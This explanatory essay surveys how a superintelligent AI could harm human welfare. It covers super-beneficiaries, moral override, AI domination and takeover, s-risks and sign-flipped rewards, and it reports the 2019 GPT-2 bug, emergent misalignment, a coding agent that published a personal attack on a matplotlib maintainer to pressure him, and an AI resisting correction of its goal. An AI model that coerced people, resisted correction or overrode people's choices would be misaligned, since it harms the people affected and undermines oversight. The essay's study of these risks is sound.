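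People rarely trade with ants, mostly because they can't explain to the ants what they want. A superintelligence could explain what it wants to people, but Soares argues that it could also replace them with something more useful. For it to trade with people instead, it would have to need work that only a real human could do.

Korinek and Suh consider jobs that a society may choose to reserve for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. But somebody has to want a human priest and be able to pay for one. If AIs or a few owners of computing power held nearly all the money, the number of such jobs would depend on their tastes.

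Being useful to an AI might also make people's lives worse. Farmers need their animals, and that need is why many of the animals live in poor conditions. A valued pet usually lives better than a farm animal, but its owner still decides whether it has young. The Gulf economies need foreign workers, but those workers haven't gained good terms as a result. Workers have generally benefited from being needed when they could also refuse to work. An AI that controlled the food supply could make refusal impossible and keep people working for little more than food.

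## What if the AI disagrees with people on moral grounds?

An AI that needed nothing from people could care about their welfare and still make them worse off if it thought morality required this. It might give their land to minds it considered happier, or ban a sport because the sport killed people.

Moral disagreement between an AI and people can lead to two kinds of loss, which are easy to confuse. Living people may have worse lives than they would have had without the AI. The future may also be less valuable than it could have been at best, even if no one alive is worse off.

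### Super-beneficiaries

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Nozick objected that this would oblige everyone to sacrifice themselves to a "utility monster", a creature that gains more from each sacrifice than people lose. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make such creatures possible. They call them super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do.

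A digital mind might take far fewer resources to keep alive than a person. If the energy one person needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, it would support 120 times as much life. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind almost instantly. The mind could also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so experience thousands of years of life in one year, although the extra speed would take more hardware.

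The AI might also feel greater pleasure than humans can. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pain. If welfare consists of satisfied desires, the designer could give the mind desires that take no resources to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist, though some versions of this theory don't count such odd desires. If welfare consists of objective goods, the mind could have more knowledge and deeper friendships than any human.

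An AI that impartially maximised total welfare would therefore have a reason to replace people, even without ill will towards them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to hand over all their resources to super-beneficiaries once these exist, and die out if people are no longer useful. The people alive at the time would lose as much as they would in an extinction from any other cause.

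Less extreme principles could also leave people with very little. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have an equal claim to it. If the digital minds copy themselves quickly enough, an equal payment will fall below what a human needs to live. If they can also vote, they will soon be the majority and control both the payments and property law.

This assumes that digital minds can be conscious, or at least have interests that count morally. If the AI were wrong about that, it would have replaced people with machines that felt nothing, and nobody would have gained.

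A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the argument conflates one being that outweighs a human with a crowd that does so collectively. Easy copying produces only the crowd. The distinction affects who would accept the conclusion, because someone who compares claims one individual at a time might favor a single mind with an enormous capacity for happiness over a human, but not a billion minds that each stood to gain no more than a human would.

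An AI might also see no moral reason to create new beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". An AI that agreed would not replace people with minds that didn't exist yet. But a strict version of this view implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, which most people reject. The view also no longer protects people once super-beneficiaries exist, because those beings then have claims like anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have a moral reason not to create such beings.

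### A ten-thousandth for people

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. To a utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. People would do well too, because total resources could be so large. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would give each person now alive about 4.6 terawatts, nearly a quarter of the power humanity uses today.

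Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary people might find the compromise at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything. Whether they would depends on how quickly extra resources stop improving people's lives. Suppose every doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings of present energy use, and reaching a ten-thousandth of it would take about 31, so people with a ten-thousandth would get about 70 per cent of the possible gain. They would get a larger share if extra wealth stopped making much difference to them well before they reached a ten-thousandth.

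However, a utilitarian AI that was certain of its moral views and of getting its way would prefer to keep the last ten-thousandth. The compromise appeals to it only if it has some doubt about either. Suppose that without an agreement each side has an even chance of getting everything. The compromise then raises what the AI can expect from 50 to 99.99 per cent of what it wants, and what people can expect from 50 to at least 70 per cent. Both sides gain by agreeing before they know which is stronger, but the stronger side would later do better by breaking the agreement.

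Some institution would therefore have to protect people's share indefinitely, even when machines greatly outnumbered and outpaced them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same.

The arrangement would also have to be morally acceptable to the digital minds. A permanent privilege for humans looks uncomfortably like racial supremacy, and Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such a privilege by asking what people would accept among themselves. If parents could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably limit how many they had. If people could copy themselves before an election, the law would probably not give every copy a full vote. Similar limits on digital minds would not necessarily be discriminatory.

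It is harder to say whether it is ethical for designers to build minds that are content with a small share. People would object to genetically engineering children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences.

### Duties that no gain can outweigh

The compromise limits what a maximising AI takes. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes an AI that doesn't always maximise. It would have duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of value could outweigh, and it would choose freely only among actions compatible with them.

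Suppose the resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries each ten times as happy, producing 100,000 times as much happiness in total. An ordinary maximiser would make the exchange, but Barrington's AI could agree that it would produce more value and still refuse.

He considers this safer than teaching an AI that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. If that belief were false, a capable AI might find out. If the designers made the belief unshakeable, the AI might draw strange conclusions from it. It could decide, for example, that human DNA must be what makes humans so valuable, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that carried it.

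The main difficulty is wording the duties. An AI that still wanted the forbidden result would look for other ways to get it that the rule didn't cover. Barrington warns that an AI banned from killing might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. It might also stop growing food for them, or persuade them not to have children. A duty never to leave anyone worse off than they would be without the AI would forbid all of this, but also almost every policy, because nearly all policies make somebody worse off.

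The designers must also decide how much risk of breaking a duty to allow. An AI that could take no risk of killing anyone couldn't even drive a van. Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation and rounding it. Suppose each killing counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A delivery with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the AI may make it. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people counts as 8,300, so the duty forbids it. But if the chance were one in a trillion, the plan would count as about 0.008, which rounds to zero, and the AI could go ahead if the gain were large enough. The AI might also split a forbidden risk into many small ones, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the risks add up.

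A threshold like this can also reward ignorance. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, many other people will die unless he fires. If an empty one is next, firing will only frighten Amber. A 1 per cent risk of killing her is low enough to count as zero, so with enough lives at stake Ronnie should fire. Had he checked the chamber first, he would never have fired, because firing would have been either murder or pointless. Barrington considers this a reasonable way for someone with absolute duties to behave. But the threshold gives an AI a reason not to check whether its plan would kill anyone, and people would usually want it to check.

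### If the AI is right

If an AI is right about what is good for people, those who resist it are mistaken, and they may lose little except their autonomy if it overrides them. If it is right about what is best for the world as a whole, people still lose whatever it takes from them. A family that gives up its house for a new hospital has lost its house, even if the hospital saves hundreds of lives. Likewise, if super-beneficiaries replaced people, a strong utilitarian argument might justify the loss but would not reduce it.

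There is a serious case for letting a wiser AI decide. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women. Often even the victims didn't see that these practices were wrong. People today may be making equally serious mistakes, for example by keeping tens of billions of farm animals in misery every year. If moral questions have correct answers, an AI that reasons better than people might find them sooner, and making it always defer to people might preserve their mistakes.

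It is unclear whether greater intelligence leads to better values. A physicist with a false theory eventually makes a wrong prediction, but Yudkowsky, quoted in Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, claims that nothing comparable corrects a bad choice of goals. On that view, an AI could reflect on its goals for a million years and only make them more consistent. Even if there are moral facts, an AI could know them all without caring about them.

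People would also have trouble telling whether the AI was right. Barrington argues that an AI that wants to kill millions of innocent people is far more likely to have gone wrong than to have discovered what people really want. The same reasoning applies to moral truth. Suppose people think there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that such killing is right, and a 1-in-100 chance that the AI has a fault that makes it want to kill. If the AI does want to kill, a fault is about 100 times as likely as a moral discovery. The argument is weaker for less shocking proposals, such as closing factory farms, because people should start out thinking those are much more likely to be right.

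Even if an AI is right about a moral question, that doesn't give it permission to impose its views. A doctor who correctly believes that an operation would save a patient still needs the patient's consent. Barrington thinks a few engineers have no right to build technology that will destroy lives and communities around the world, however much value it creates. Even elected officials aren't entitled to do whatever they expect to produce the best results.

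This reply is most convincing when only the person's own life is at stake. The law protects children from cruel parents whether or not the parents agree. An AI that closed factory farms would override people for the sake of animals, and people might mostly lose cheap meat. The objection in that case is more that nobody gave the AI the authority to make laws than that people have a right to go on as before.

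### A ban on climbing

Suppose a mountain valley has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 2,000 climb. Climbing kills about five of them a year, but they love it and understand the danger. An AI that governs the valley bans climbing. Climbers' families no longer spend their weekends waiting for bad news, and average life satisfaction in the valley rises from 6 to 7.

| Group | Before the ban | After the ban | Change in WELLBYs a year |
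|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 climbers | 7.0 | 5.0 | −4,000 |
| 8,000 others | 5.75 | 7.5 | +14,000 |
| Whole valley | 6.0 | 7.0 | +10,000 |

The ban also saves lives. If each climber who would have died lives another 40 years at a score of 5, and the neutral point is 2, each year of the ban adds 600 WELLBYs.

On the experience theory, the ban harms the climbers but benefits the valley, provided people's feelings have changed in line with their scores. A strict hedonist who adds up everyone's feelings would probably approve. If the AI could also make the climbers forget that they had ever enjoyed climbing, he would object only if forgetting made them feel worse.

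On the desire theory, the climbers lose something, because they fully understood the risks and still wanted to climb. It is less clear whether the valley gains. A woman who wants her husband to stay off the mountain gets her wish, but some versions of the theory count only desires about one's own life, and her desire is partly about her husband's. The higher scores don't show that the valley gains, because someone can be more satisfied with life and still want the ban lifted.

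On an objective list theory of welfare, people in the valley gain health and longer lives but lose achievement, and autonomy if that is on the list. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much each of these counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a future society might be broadly free but ban the most valuable goods, perhaps because it considered them unnatural, much as nearly all countries now ban most recreational drugs. If climbing were such a good, people's lives could get worse while their scores went up.

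The rise from 6 to 7 is also relative to the valley's past. If better equipment and forecasts would have raised the average to 6.5 without the AI, the ban has gained only half a point over baseline value.

A superintelligence could probably do better than banning climbing. It could predict avalanches and keep a rescue drone beside every climber, so the families could relax while the climbers went on climbing. The more capable the AI is, the less often it should need to forbid things for people's own good. The exception is climbers who value the danger itself, since making the mountain safe would take that away just as a ban would.

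### Living under a benevolent ruler

Governments also restrict people for their own good, for example by requiring seat belts, but voters can change those laws. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster however kind the computers were.

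He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A dog may be free to roam the house, for example, but only because its owner allows it.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. People couldn't do either with a superintelligence, so he rejects the reply that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people isn't enough for him, because it could still harm them if it did want to. He thinks only an AI unable to act against people's interests would leave them free, and he doubts anyone could build one.

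According to Sparrow, people who lived at an AI's mercy would also try to please it, worry about its moods and find it harder to make plans. Those effects can count as harms on all three theories of welfare. Domination that nobody noticed or minded would not harm people on the experience theory, and it would harm them on an objective list only if the list included political freedom. Sparrow gives a strong reason to avoid such an AI, but he doesn't say how much welfare people would lose.

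Existing surveys can't supply the figure, because people under a lenient AI might well tell Gallup they were satisfied with their freedom even though, by Pettit's definition, the AI would still dominate them.

Others think how well people are treated matters more than the balance of power. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thought it would be acceptable for people to receive less than 1 per cent of all income if they lived comfortably and were treated well, and considered this more or less the default outcome. Sparrow would call these people unfree even if they lived well.

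Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AIs will seize vast power isn't enough to show that people will be disempowered. Whether that follows depends partly on what disempowerment means. If it means losing the ability to steer the future, an AI could hold overwhelming power and still let people steer most of their future, by using its power only to prevent wars and leaving every other decision to them. If it means domination as Pettit defines it, seizing vast power is almost enough to disempower people, because holding that power over them is already domination.

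### Disagreement among people

Giving the power to a human wouldn't guarantee better values. Carlsmith argues that human moral systems agree in ordinary life mainly because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. He argues that they diverge sharply when someone turns them into precise goals and pursues those goals with enormous power. For example, classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, support many of the same charities today. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might eliminate all life so that nothing could suffer.

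AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss. Yudkowsky considers a future that endlessly repeats one best moment worthless, but Carlsmith has friends who would be glad of it.

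Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the substantial and convenient assumption that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Even classical utilitarians could end up divided over which kind of pleasure to produce. If every small difference in values were fatal, nobody could safely trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and uses the argument to cast doubt on the idea that every small difference is fatal. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than an AI with some arbitrary goal.

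People with different values live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs on everyone. Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger comes partly from unbalanced power. Many AIs with different values wouldn't be enough to restore the balance, because they might make deals with one another and leave people out. Someone who cares about people also has to have enough power to protect them.

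A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary population growth also adds people whose values differ from one's own, and this doesn't seem to make anyone's life worse. The commenter allowed that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. This is a good objection to the idea that every newcomer with different values is a threat, but newcomers so far have been about as strong as the people already here and have needed to trade with them.

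### What a moral error could forfeit

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how much value the world could lose even if nobody alive suffered. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The best feasible future is one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the ways humanity's future could go. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5, meaning it is at least as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

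Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, wars have ended, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this future, which most people would presumably call mostly great, probably isn't, because a single moral error could forfeit most of the value it could have had. Its inhabitants might, for example, mistreat digital minds, have the wrong theory of welfare, or stay on one planet when they should have spread to others.

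They illustrate this by treating value as the product of several factors. If four factors are 1 and a fifth is 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48, and three-quarters score below 0.034. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of positive numbers is never negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

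The losses are largest on views where value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or neutral. It could contain billions of excellent lives.

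Such a future would lose almost all possible value without harming anyone now alive, and it is also possible to harm people now alive while losing little of that value. The table shows both kinds of loss, and the assessments in its last column are based on total welfare.

| Outcome | What living people lose compared with having no AI | How much possible future value the world loses |
|---|---|---|
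| Super-beneficiaries replace people and are as happy as the AI expected | Everything | Almost none |
| Digital minds replace people but feel nothing | Everything | All of it |
| People keep 0.01 per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest | Nothing, and they probably gain a lot | About 0.01 per cent |
| People live in a common-sense utopia in one solar system | Nothing, and they gain a lot | Nearly all of it |

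An AI that cared only about the last column might gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this seems fanatical.

One response is to cap how good a future can be, at a level low enough that a single happy solar system would reach at least half the maximum. But if the badness of suffering is capped in a similar way, one solar system's worth of misery spread among billions of excellent galaxies could bring the total below half. An AI with this view might take extreme measures to remove the last traces of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of views on which mostly great futures are easy to reach, and they doubt that those views are right.

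An AI that was unsure which moral view was right wouldn't necessarily be cautious. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. They evaluate both options using three methods of combining uncertain moral views. One strongly favours the cautious option, another slightly favours it, and the third strongly favours the ambitious one.

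## Could the outcome be worse than extinction?

Whether to accept a small chance of dystopia for a better chance of a near-best future depends on how bad the dystopia could be. It would be worse than extinction for the people in it if they lived below the neutral point and could never recover enough to make up for it.

Many people consider some lives worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed worse than death. They were judging these states in advance, and people who end up in them may judge them differently. But some people with severe conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

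An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, but the outcome need not be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a hundred of these were in agony, they would number nearly a trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived, but the rest might be happy. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome. In a "net" suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, they outnumber them among everyone who will ever live. If a happy life counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1, only the pan-generational outcome of the three is worse overall than nobody existing.

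### Suffering that nobody wants

An AI could cause this much suffering without hating anyone. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways this could happen, which they call suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realisation.

Suffering subroutines are lesser agents, such as worker robots, that an AI builds and that happen to feel pain. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour. If it is also the easiest way to stop a robot from damaging itself, an AI that didn't care about suffering might build billions of robots that feel it. Those robots might feel little besides suffering. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific responses, while joy leads animals to play, which builds skills and friendships they can use later. An AI that wanted obedient workers and met all their needs would therefore have more use for fear than for joy.

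Nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, an AI might rarely create suffering by accident. The philosopher David Pearce argues that minds could be guided entirely by different degrees of pleasure, but an AI would need some reason to build them that way.

Even a benevolent AI might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in colonising space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing painless robots took a day, a utilitarian AI that believed this figure would count the delay as a loss of about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ lives, so it would send out the suffering robots unless there were an enormous number of them.

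Mind crime is the mistreatment of conscious simulations. An AI that wanted to understand people might simulate them in so much detail that the simulations were conscious, put them in whatever situations it wanted to study, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals. People could also create and mistreat conscious simulations if an AI let them. If the AI gave each of 8.3 billion people a galaxy with no rules, and one person in a million was a sadist, sadists would control 8,300 galaxies.

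Most of the victims in these scenarios would not be people now alive. Anyone who counts only living people's welfare can ignore nearly all of this suffering, though ignoring an exact simulation of a human being is hard to justify.

### Threats

Powerful agents might also cause suffering to put pressure on one another. Suppose one AI cares about people and controls a thousand galaxies, and a rival threatens to create a trillion tormented minds unless it gets one of those galaxies. The rival doesn't want anyone to suffer, but it knows that the first AI wants to prevent suffering.

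If the rival knew that the first AI would never give in, the threat would be pointless, because carrying it out would use up resources and gain nothing. But the rival might misjudge this, or might have already committed itself to carrying out its threats to make them credible. An AI that is indifferent to suffering can't be threatened in this way. An AI's concern for people therefore protects them from that AI but also makes them valuable hostages for its rivals. For the same reason, Sotala and Gloor warn that, in a world with several superintelligences, an AI shouldn't be given the simple fallback goal of reducing suffering.

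An AI agent has already used harm as leverage, on a very small scale. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used plotting software package, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. We can't infer much from one incident about how superintelligences would bargain, but it shows that an AI can turn to coercion in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

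### Almost the right values

In flawed realisation, an AI gets most human values right but something important wrong. Sotala and Gloor point out that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values partly from such people might build a society that is strict about propriety but lets its members suffer.

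Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong could cause much more suffering than an indifferent one. The usual example of an indifferent AI is a paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips and has no reason to keep people alive. As designers move an AI's goals closer to human values, it becomes more likely to aim for a world full of people or similar minds. If it gets one feature of their lives wrong, they could suffer as a result.

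In SignFlip, one of two scenarios Tomasik gives, an AI is tasked with maximising V, a perfect representation of human values. A cosmic ray hits the computer's memory and turns V into −V. The AI now creates the world people would hate most, and that world is worse if the AI knows their values better. If campaigners had persuaded people to care about insects, the AI would also torment ants.

The proof that people lose at most 2ε requires an AI's values to be close to theirs on every outcome, so it does not apply to SignFlip. SignFlip is a near miss only in the sense that the design mistake is small. V and −V differ by one symbol in the program, but they rank every pair of outcomes in opposite order, except where people are indifferent.

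Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example. Error-correcting memory could guard against errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could each specify V so that one team's slip would stand out. But people make such slips. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied that a fraudulent email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply exposed the campaign chairman's account to hackers, while a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

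In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Each would suffer far less than a victim of SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to make them suffer, but there could be a great many of them. Suppose the neutral point on the life-satisfaction ladder is 2, and the AI replaced humanity with a trillion minds at 1. Their welfare would total −1,000 billion WELLBYs a year, compared with +27.4 billion for today's population. The yearly loss would be more than 37 times the loss from extinction.

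Tomasik also offers a calculation in which even a tiny chance of SignFlip matters. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimised suffering could remove only that millionth, but if its goal were reversed, it would create all the rest. Giving an AI this goal would therefore increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million. The threshold depends entirely on the default, and would be one in a hundred if the future otherwise contained a hundredth of the possible suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about its conclusion.

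### The flipped reward of 2019

A sign error of this kind has already occurred in a much weaker system. In 2019, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the training included the usual penalty for moving too far from ordinary language.

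A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text. The full reward includes the penalty, so reversing it pays the model for abandoning ordinary language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two flips cancelled out there. The model ended up maximising

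−r − β·D,

where r is the reward model's score and β·D is the divergence penalty. In effect, it was looking for fluent text that the labellers would hate.

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. But the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. They suggested that letting any labeller stop the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line, could have prevented this.

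The incident shows that a sign error can make a system competently do the opposite of its task rather than just break down. The labellers' instructions made the result worse because they singled out a kind of text to rate as very bad. But the model only reached the bottom of the labellers' scale for short pieces of writing, which is far from the worst outcome for human welfare. The error was also obvious once someone looked.

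Later experiments showed that a bad reward can have much broader effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in narrow fields such as law and car maintenance. In many cases, it began to show malicious intent or promote crime in reply to unrelated questions. In a similar experiment, they trained GPT-4o on examples of bad advice about cars. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

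A reward is only a number, so it contains too little information to specify a villain in any detail. Wang and colleagues infer that the model may already have contained a representation of one. They found that strengthening an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and that weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open models. By strengthening single features, they got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

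So an AI may not need a perfect description of human values to turn against them, because its training text describes many people who turned against them. Still, an AI that acts like a storybook villain is far less bad than one that minimises V, and these models only gave bad answers to test questions. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, and the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed the problem before ordinary tests did.

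### Would anyone notice?

The developers of a powerful AI would probably notice a reversed goal during training. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the 2019 incident, includes the argument that a system learning from scratch would misbehave long before it was clever enough to hide its misbehavior or resist being switched off. The argument is weaker for a system that is already very capable when it gets its goal. GPT-2 could write before OpenAI added the reward, and today's developers also start with models that have learned a great deal from text.

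Less obvious errors can last much longer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that let the reward depend on about 8 per cent of one model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but hides its real aims. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic also overlooked 141,006 cases in which an AI had unintended internet access during an evaluation, until it did a large review after the incidents at OpenAI.

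OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" style of answer accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The style produced 2.5 per cent of responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other styles, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had the same habit because its training started before anyone found the cause. A slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is could pass from one model to the next in the same way, and would be harder to notice than repeated mentions of goblins.

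A superintelligence would surely realise that its makers had intended something else, but as Tomasik points out, it might not care. An AI whose goal is −V has no reason to restore V, and would probably resist anyone who tried.

Designers could make a reversal less dangerous. Yudkowsky suggests never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out which worlds people would find worse than death. A related idea is to give it an even stronger dislike of something harmless, such as a particular pattern of pebbles. If the sign of its whole goal flipped, it would cover the world in pebble patterns. That might still kill everyone, but the AI would have no reason to torture them. This safeguard fails if the sign flips only for the part of the goal that concerns people.

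### How narrow is the range of near misses?

SignFlip requires an AI that is very good at achieving its goals and has an accurate description of what people value, with the sign reversed. If the description were poor, reversing it would mostly produce something people didn't care about. MisconfiguredMinds requires much less, only that the AI aim for a great many minds and be wrong about what makes their lives good. Such mistakes seem more likely than a reversal, but many would make life duller or lonelier without pushing it below the neutral point.

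Intense suffering and intense happiness presumably need a rather specific arrangement of matter, like the spider-shaped buildings in the Minecraft example, so an indifferent AI should produce little of either. Indifference therefore points towards orthogonal value rather than the worst case. The exceptions are workers that feel pain and conscious simulations, which the AI might create if it found them useful.

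These exceptions make Tomasik doubt that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever that helped it make paperclips. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of consciousness might also create far fewer conscious minds than a perfectly aligned one. He thinks SignFlip and its more realistic relatives could be bad enough to outweigh these points even if such scenarios are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

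The chance that survivors would be living under a misaligned AI depends on how often failed alignment kills everyone. Suppose alignment has an even chance of success, and failure kills everyone nine times out of ten. Then only about 9 per cent of the futures with survivors involve a misaligned AI. If failure kills everyone only a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt estimates for a takeover, the share rises to 43 per cent. Many of these survivors might be comfortable, so these figures are upper limits on the share of futures with survivors in which people live badly under a misaligned AI.

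The argument also implies that more alignment research could increase or reduce the risk of a near miss, depending on how much has already been done. Without any research, an AI's goals would be so far from human values that a near miss would be very unlikely, and perfect research would rule one out, so the risk is greatest somewhere in between. This applies only to near misses, and people who want a happy future still have strong reasons to do the research.

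### Likelihood and the weight of suffering

Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction but give no number. One participant in the forum discussion would initially have put the chance of a sign error causing a catastrophe worse than extinction at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered that estimate about tenfold after hearing the objections. Another gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Both forum estimates are guesses, and the second is about extinction rather than suffering.

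There are also reasons to expect happiness to outweigh suffering. People mostly tolerate cruelty such as factory farming because it is convenient, and better technology may remove that reason. Shulman adds that a rich civilisation might build minds to feel as much pleasure as possible, or as much pain. If extreme pleasure and extreme pain take equal energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could make happiness dominate. These reasons make net suffering less likely, but there could still be an enormous amount of suffering alongside the happiness.

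A very unlikely outcome can still matter if it is bad enough. If an outcome is 3,000 times as bad as extinction, a 1-in-30,000 chance of it contributes as much expected loss as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The trillion minds living at 1 on the ladder fall far short of that level of harm, but a hundred trillion would exceed it. The number of minds can therefore matter more than anything we know about the probability. Some people refuse to base decisions on such tiny probabilities, because they would then have to take almost any story seriously if its stakes were high enough.

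For the 8.3 billion people now alive, the life-satisfaction ladder almost certainly understates how bad things could get. If the neutral point is 2, everyone falling to 0, the lowest possible score, would be a yearly loss only 1.6 times that from extinction. Someone being tortured would presumably answer 0, as many Afghans did in 2022, though most people would think a year of torture far worse than a year of those Afghans' lives.

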